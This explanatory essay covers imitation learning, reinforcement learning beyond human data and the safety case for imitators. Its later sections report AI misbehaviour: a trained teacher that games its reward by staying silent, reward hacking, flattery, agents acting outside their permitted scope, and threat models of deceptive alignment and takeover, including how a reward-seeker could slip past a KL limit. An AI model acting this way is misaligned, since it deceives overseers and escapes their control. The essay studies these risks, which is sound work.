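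Whether a model imitates the right specialist depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about codes correctly, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal texts and the cryptographer writes the rest, and the reverse holds for texts about codes, a model that copies the texts exactly will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. It beats both of them without lowering the temperature. The model is still only as accurate as the texts it copies, but those texts are more accurate overall than either specialist because each writes mostly about what they know.

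For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copy can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is how well each expert does on question x, and g is the probability that a text about x comes from that expert. In the example, this works out at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the cryptographer wrote 80% of the legal texts and the lawyer 80% of those about codes, the value would be −0.36 and the model would score 42%, worse than either of them.

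In the matching experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas. But even the experts who strayed most were five times as likely to include a fact from an area they knew perfectly as one from an area they knew nothing about. People on internet forums may stray more than that, and the experiment didn't test that case.

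### Questions that nobody in the data can answer

Answering some questions requires combining facts from two people. For example, if one expert knows only which town a composer was born in, and another knows only which country that town is in, neither can say which country the composer comes from. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 two-step answers that individual experts did know, to show it what two-step questions look like. They then asked it two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

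The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but got only 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names often appear together. Wording the facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When it could write down the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into choosing the right expert, since some expert knew each step.

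The web of facts contained all the answers before training began. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. A model that combined the two experts' facts could give an answer that neither expert knew, but it wouldn't have invented a new method in geography.

### Ranking poor attempts

Five years before the chess experiments, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presented another way to do better than the demonstrator. Its method, T-REX, starts with several poor attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give higher-ranked attempts a higher total reward, using the same formula that preference learning uses to compare two outputs. Reinforcement learning then trains a second system to earn as much of this reward as possible.

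Suppose a simulated robot covers 2, 4 and 6 metres in three attempts, and someone ranks the longest first. Ordinary IRL finds a reward function that makes the attempts look nearly optimal, so that function is unlikely to favour going further than 6 metres. T-REX instead fits a reward function that explains the ranking, such as a reward for moving forward, which implies that 12 metres would be better still.

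Brown and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots and Atari games, where it often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The walking demonstrations came from partly trained programs, which the researchers ranked by their true scores, so the rankings started out accurate. The method still worked when the rankings contained a lot of noise. It also worked without a separate ranking when the demonstrator was a beginner who gradually improved, because the researchers could assume that later attempts were usually better.

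Ranking the attempts adds a judgment about which differences between them matter, which the attempts alone don't contain. The ranking rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations. It also rules out the interpretation that the robot was trying to stay still and failing.

The ranking doesn't show how far the improvement should go. Suppose the doughnut buyer looks back on weeks with one, three and five doughnuts, and ranks them in that order, best first. He might be happiest with none, or one a week might be his ideal compromise. Both fit the ranking, but a system that extrapolates the trend will leave him with none.

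*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) repeats the claim that an imitator cannot outperform the expert without a true reward or some correcting signal. The chess results show that this claim is too strong, since the models outperformed the players they imitated without either. But an imitator does need one of them to correct an error that the data consistently repeat. The paper's own method outperforms a flawed expert by also trying actions in the environment and learning from the rewards, so its extra information comes from experience instead of a ranking.

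### Whether imitation can teach a system to keep learning

All these experiments test a system after it has finished training. People keep learning, and a person who can't solve a problem today may be able to after a year of study. Researchers call this ability to keep improving continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems don't have it built in. If you explain something to a language model and then start a new conversation, it usually won't remember your explanation.

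In March 2026, Byrnes, who had earlier disputed the need for an empathy module, argued that imitation can't teach a system to learn continually as people do. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A second program, a network of the type used in language models, learns to predict the first one's moves. Developers then freeze the second program's weights and let it play.

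Byrnes thinks imitation can capture a snapshot of a learner. But he doesn't think this network would keep improving, as the original program might, over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything it had seen. The program improves through millions of changes to its weights, each building on the last. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only the temporary calculations it makes while choosing a move.

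Only an imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program and find the one the learner was running. Byrnes says the only practical way to find out what a large learning process will do after millions of steps is to run it. But a system that runs it is learning by that process and no longer by imitation.

Byrnes applies the same argument to people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because other people have written about that subject. He doubts that it could imitate how Joe changes over years of developing a field that isn't in the training data. In the discussion under his post, he says the argument also covers systems trained by reinforcement learning to keep learning as they run. But he warns against concluding from it that language models can't become superintelligent.

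One commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself, such as where to look the next time it encounters a certain bug. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so it can reason in writing for many more steps than a single pass through the network allows. Further training could also reward the model for writing notes that help it later.

Byrnes responds with another thought experiment. Suppose researchers removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then gave the model several textbooks on the subject and a difficult problem. He predicts that it would fail, because each concept makes sense only to a reader who already understands the previous ones. A student would need weeks to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she studied. The model's weights would stay the same however much it wrote, so its own notes would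 be as hard for it to understand as the textbooks.

The commenter agreed that current models would do badly, but thought a future one might learn to write explanations it could absorb quickly. They also suggested that automating AI research might not require concepts as new as linear algebra would be to that model. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are making predictions.

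He gives the same answer for a model that can read all ten million moves at once. Some small-scale evidence points the other way. Another commenter reported training a small network to imitate a simple strategy for slot-machine games over 50 steps, and said it kept learning successfully until step 100. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few steps of learning in its temporary calculations. The disagreement is over whether this could extend to millions of steps that build on one another.

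Some published studies claim to show networks learning how to learn by watching another system. Byrnes objects that these studies don't distinguish learning how to learn from learning what the other system discovered. If you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat the final enemy in a video game, you may beat it in two, but only because you have seen the trick. He suggests training the imitator on a recording that ends while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the imitator exceeds the teacher's best recorded score. A commenter offered one study as a counterexample, but after some discussion the two agreed that its graph didn't show the imitator doing this.

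**Imitation over longer timescales.** Another alignment researcher argued that since people learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. To predict what Joe will do after six months of study, a system would have to learn what he learns in that time. It could do this by changing its own weights as it runs, and developers could use imitation to train how it changes them. The researcher thinks rich enough temporary calculations might also let it learn.

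Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle. If developers wrote down a family of learning procedures that included the human one, data on people's behaviour could help identify it. But he thinks that in practice, making a machine learn like a person would require reverse-engineering the brain. So the two disagree about whether copying people could, in practice, teach a system to learn as they do. If the system's way of learning doesn't come from copying people, the system is only partly an imitator, and arguments that imitation is safe may not apply to the part that isn't imitated.

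### Which errors the cap still covers

The original cap still holds for an exact copy of one person. For a single choice, an imitator that takes the person's most likely action does better than the copy whenever that action is better than the person's average. It removes all of the person's errors only if that action is the best one available, which is also the condition Skalse and Abate found for the noisy-choice model. The table applies this to the doughnut buyer, assuming, as before, that each doughnut leaves him 2 units worse off.

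| How often he buys a doughnut | Average effect of copying him exactly | Average effect of taking his likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 evenings in 10 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 7 evenings in 10 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

If buying doughnuts is an occasional lapse, the second assistant corrects it completely. If it is a habit, that assistant makes it worse.

Learning from more people helps correct a bias only if most of them don't share it, or if people who have overcome it write most of the advice. If nearly everyone gives too little weight to the distant future, for example, neither lowering the temperature nor learning from more people will remove that bias. A ranking could help, but the people who make it may have the same bias. The experiments also don't show imitation alone producing an idea that wasn't already implicit in what people had written.

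Always taking the most likely action also assumes a very simple model of mistakes, in which any unusual action is an error. That assumption is often reasonable in chess, where all the players want to win, but less so for tastes. If 60% of people want tea and 40% want coffee, a machine that treats the coffee drinkers as tea drinkers who made a mistake will bring everyone tea. Zhang and colleagues could test whether the most common moves were better by playing 300 games, but no such test would show that the coffee drinkers are wrong.

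## From late 2024: training beyond human data, and what is lost with imitation

A model that imitates people can avoid their scattered errors, but it repeats any error that most of them share. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can remove shared errors too. A computer marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely, whether or not a person would have written them. Even if 99% of people who try a puzzle make the same mistake, training that rewards only correct answers can teach a model to solve it as the other 1% do.

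### Go without human games

This change came first in Go. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to predict strong players' moves, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules, started with random moves and learned entirely from games against itself. Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

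They also trained a similar network to predict the moves in human games. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught network played better. Predicting human moves was therefore a different goal from playing well. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the program could measure its progress without human judgment.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They argue that training a model on human examples of reasoning caps its performance and keeps it from finding better methods that people don't use. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model called R1-Zero without the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions.

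The training started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had learned to predict text. It made 16 attempts at each question, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and, with equal weight, the required layout. The reward didn't depend on how the model reasoned. Each attempt then received a score relative to the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

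where r is the attempt's own reward. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If we ignore the reward for layout and suppose that one attempt in 16 is correct, that attempt scores about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it how during this training.

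Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch, R1-Zero started with a base model that had learned from a vast amount of human writing and could already solve some of the problems.

R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained another model, R1, on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then put it through several more rounds of training. The table gives percentage scores for R1-Zero, an early version of R1 and the finished model.

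| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop in reasoning to the small number of examples. The finished model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but still scored lower on the olympiad and the science questions. The two models differ in too many ways to conclude that imitating people caused the lower scores.

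### Whether the training adds abilities

R1-Zero might have learned new abilities, or it might have learned to do reliably what the base model could already do occasionally. Researchers have studied which of these happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as this kind of training is called.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt has a chance 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it within k attempts. The table illustrates this with two invented problems.

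| Model | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average for 1 attempt | Average for 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes this model four times as successful on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

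A base model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. The base model was also quite likely to produce the trained models' solutions.

A small model could solve a wider range of problems after imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. In that comparison, imitation added abilities that reinforcement learning didn't, because the small model was learning from a better one. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggest that better exploration might change it.

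Later experiments have found exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, the model became able to solve some of them, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through its training on text, and reports gains whether the model was allowed one attempt or 32. When the model first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable, which the researchers suspect is because it had less left to discover.

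If RLVR only made the base model favour its likelier solutions, a method like lowering the temperature should produce the same gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that favoured whole solutions to which the base model gave high probability. The method helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised a small model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%.

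They then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top-ranked next token (a word or part of one) wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. So the base model could write most of a good solution, but it needed the trained model's tokens at a few points that changed what it wrote next.

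In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the experiments disagree because the effect depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves a problem, reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often. If it can carry out each step but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination only if the model occasionally succeeds by chance. With 16 attempts per question, a solution that appears in one attempt out of five will turn up in 97% of groups, while one that appears once in 100,000 attempts will turn up in only 0.016%.

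In Qu's experiments on three small language models, some could reliably perform every step but still failed to improve with reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on complete combinations then allowed it to produce large gains. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved but takes a similar view, that new behaviour is most likely to emerge near the edge of what the base model can do.

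*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test in which a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19. Because of this result, the developers cancelled a longer run that would have provided more evidence on prolonged training. They acknowledge that a different recipe for prolonged training might have expanded the model's abilities.

Even without adding abilities, this training can make a system better than its demonstrators. If a model used to solve a problem once in 256 attempts and learns to solve it on the first, it may outperform everyone whose writing it learned from.

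### Mathematics in late 2026

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported the same month that the collection includes a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without Lean proofs.

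A new theorem can't be a copy of one in the training data, so results that survive checking would be good evidence that AI systems can go beyond what people have written. They wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since a model might also find a proof by combining known methods or by making very many attempts. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders can't compare it with its base model, as Yue and colleagues did with the models they studied.

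### What a grader can't check

A proof can be tested for validity regardless of what its reader wants, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether the doughnut buyer should have a doughnut. A grader could check whether a shopping assistant's order arrived by six at the right price, but not whether the order was good for the buyer.

Guo and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with writing and general helpfulness, for which they had no reliable rule. They used reward models fitted to preferences between pairs of responses, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* also contrasts mathematics and coding, which have checkable answers, with people's reading preferences, which are subjective.

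### The safety case for imitation

Training a system by rewarding results also removes a reason to expect it to behave like a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested in July had acted outside their permitted scope. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, but it makes it more urgent to ask what imitation would have prevented.

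In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes an imitator to be accurate.

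The argument is about extinction after a takeover, not every kind of harm. People have started wars and committed fraud, so an accurate imitator might do the same. The argument also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in unfamiliar situations. A thousand fast copies of an engineer, all working together, would be in a situation no engineer has faced.

Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. The table lists the name they give each argument and its source.

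| Argument | Origin | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Yudkowsky, 2008 | A part that decides what to think about seizes resources to improve its predictions |
| Cartesian demon | Christiano, 2016 | The predictor repeats harmful errors that imagined beings have put into its data |
| Simplicity of optimality | David Krueger, 2019 | The system learns to achieve a goal perfectly because that is simpler than achieving it as a person would |
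| Character destiny | Gwern Branwen, 2022 | The system continues a story in which an AI takes over |
| Rational subroutine | Yudkowsky, 2023 | The ability to simulate human planning becomes a planner with its own ends |
| Deceptive alignment | Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A part with its own goals imitates people during training and pursues those goals later |

The Cartesian demon argument starts from the fact that a good predictor has to weigh many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data because they suspect someone is using a predictor to make decisions. Their broadcast would match the human record exactly for a long time, then include an error that helps them gain control of our world. If the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, it will reproduce the error.

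Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose our world at random from all the worlds worth exploiting. A simpler explanation is that the data come from a random world of that kind, with no beings involved. Suppose picking out our data from those worlds takes 300 bits, and describing the beings and their scheme takes 50 more (both numbers are invented). The explanation with the beings is then 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times less likely.

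Christiano had suggested that the beings might have an advantage because specifying where in the world the data come from already takes many bits. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would also have to find that location. They say Christiano seemed to accept this in an earlier exchange, but that his position was unclear from later conversations. Christiano thinks only that the argument might be correct for the AI systems people will build.

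In the deceptive alignment argument, training produces what Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, a part of the system with its own goals. The subagent works out that training will change it if the system imitates people badly, so it lets the system imitate them well until training ends, when it can safely act on its own goals.

Their first objection is that the subagent would have no reason to form those beliefs. During training, its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends with a prediction. Because it helps predict people, it may know a lot about the outside world without representing itself as something that persists and can affect that world.

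They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself from change. To imitate people, the system must contain another part that calculates what a person would do. Throughout training, the subagent is useful only for approving that part's answer, and a fixed instruction to approve it would work just as well. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the subagent's parameters for something more useful.

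Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this second objection isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. For example, the two parts might share parameters, though Cohen and Hutter think the same pressure would probably still apply. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and gave examples involving reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The objections make the danger less plausible, but they are arguments about what training should produce, with no experiments to support them.

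Even if imitators are safe, companies may choose more capable systems, as Shah warned. Cohen and Hutter think governments will have to restrict the spread of systems that plan over the long term, and they recommend that regulators treat imitators more leniently.

### Reward with a limit on strangeness

A common compromise starts with an imitator and trains it to earn rewards, but penalises it for moving too far from where it started. The system looks for the policy π that maximises

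E[r] − λD(π‖π₀)

Here E[r] is the expected reward, π₀ is the imitator and D is the KL divergence. A larger λ makes it more expensive to differ from the imitator. For a single choice, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/λ)

This policy starts with the imitator's probabilities and increases those of actions with higher rewards.

In the earlier business-plan example, 60% of raters preferred the flattering answer to the correction, so its fitted reward was about 0.41 higher. Suppose the imitator also praises the plan 60% of the time.

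| Penalty λ | How often the trained system praises the plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Training barely changes the imitator under a heavy penalty, while under a light one the system almost always flatters. The penalty can slow the move towards a mistaken reward, but it doesn't help the system detect the mistake.

As with the block-stacking robot, the divergence is infinite if the system ever does something the imitator never would. If the system always does something the imitator does with probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q), so a total divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain when the imitator had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing it.

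The penalty also has to be measured against a fixed imitator to limit how far the system can eventually move. DeepSeek set λ to only 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. This setup limits sudden changes, but the model can still drift a long way from where it started.

### Why a learned imitator may be too permissive

Developers usually can't compare a system with a person's true policy, so they compare it with a model that has learned to predict the person. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024; revised conference version 2025), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this substitution can make the limit unreliable.

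The predictor may give a small probability to actions that the person would never take, because it was trained on too little data to rule them out. Suppose it gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that always takes the action has a divergence from the predictor of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. A limit of 10 nats on divergence from the predictor would allow this system.

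Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every explanation a computer could express and gives shorter ones more probability. It shows that something new can always give such a system an opening. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted person.
2. Add instructions to behave identically until some event happens for the first time, then switch to earning as much reward as possible.
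3. If the event has never happened, the altered program fits the person's past behaviour exactly as well as the original.
4. If the added instructions take Δ bits, the predictor must give the altered program at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's probability.
5. When the event happens, a reward-seeking system can switch to that behaviour at a total cost of at most Δ bits of divergence.

In the theorem, Δ is roughly the length of the instructions for the reward, the new event and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant. If Δ is 20 bits, the altered program is at least about one-millionth as likely as the original, and the whole switch requires at most 13.9 nats. That limit doesn't increase if the system goes on behaving that way for years.

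More data about the person gives little extra protection. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complicated to describe, but extremely slowly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The result applies only to rewards for which getting close to the maximum would be harmful, for instance because the surest way to earn reward is to take control of how people assign it. Nobody can build the ideal predictor, but the paper treats it as a model of very careful reasoning and suggests that a problem with it is a reason to worry about increasingly capable predictors.

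They tested part of the argument by training a system to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model, played the student and was also the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher received a higher reward when another model judged the student's replies more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

The teacher learned to stay silent, and the student often stayed silent in response. This was an easy way to collect a moderate reward repeatedly. With a total limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of the limit near the start, and continuing the pattern used little more of it. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations.

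GPT-3.5 compared conversations and judged the original model's teaching better than the trained teacher's 84.7% of the time under a limit of 10 nats, and 88.7% under a limit of 20. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher had moved further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral implied.

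The experiment supports the claim that a system can use a small allowance to settle into simple behaviour that people rarely show. But it had only three runs at the higher limit and four at the lower, one of which the researchers discarded because it hadn't learned enough. It also didn't test the theorem's claim that seeking the maximum reward is itself simple enough to exploit.

### Asking when the models disagree

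As an alternative, the researchers propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already developed the theory. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

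For example, two models might agree that the doughnut buyer usually buys one doughnut but disagree about whether he might buy the whole bakery.

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a doughnut | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Walk home | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Buy the bakery | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask him | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary average of the models would leave a 5% chance of buying the bakery, which a reward-seeking system could increase. The cautious imitator gives it zero probability because one plausible model does. As long as the set of plausible models includes the correct model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any system within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person.

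The imitator should need less help as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability that it asks for help at each step, summed over all time, is finite. If it asked with 10% probability at every step forever, each step would add 0.001 and the sum would be infinite.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Developers could approximate it with several separately trained models, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The system would also sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

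A limit based on what a person might do can also exclude useful actions. People might gladly reward a system for curing a disease by a method that none of them would have tried. A looser limit would allow more of these methods, but also more of the actions the limit is meant to prevent. The researchers expect their proposal to allow performance somewhat above human level, but don't claim it would allow the best possible performance.

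Asking for help also doesn't correct the person's mistakes, since the doughnut buyer may respond by buying a doughnut he later regrets.
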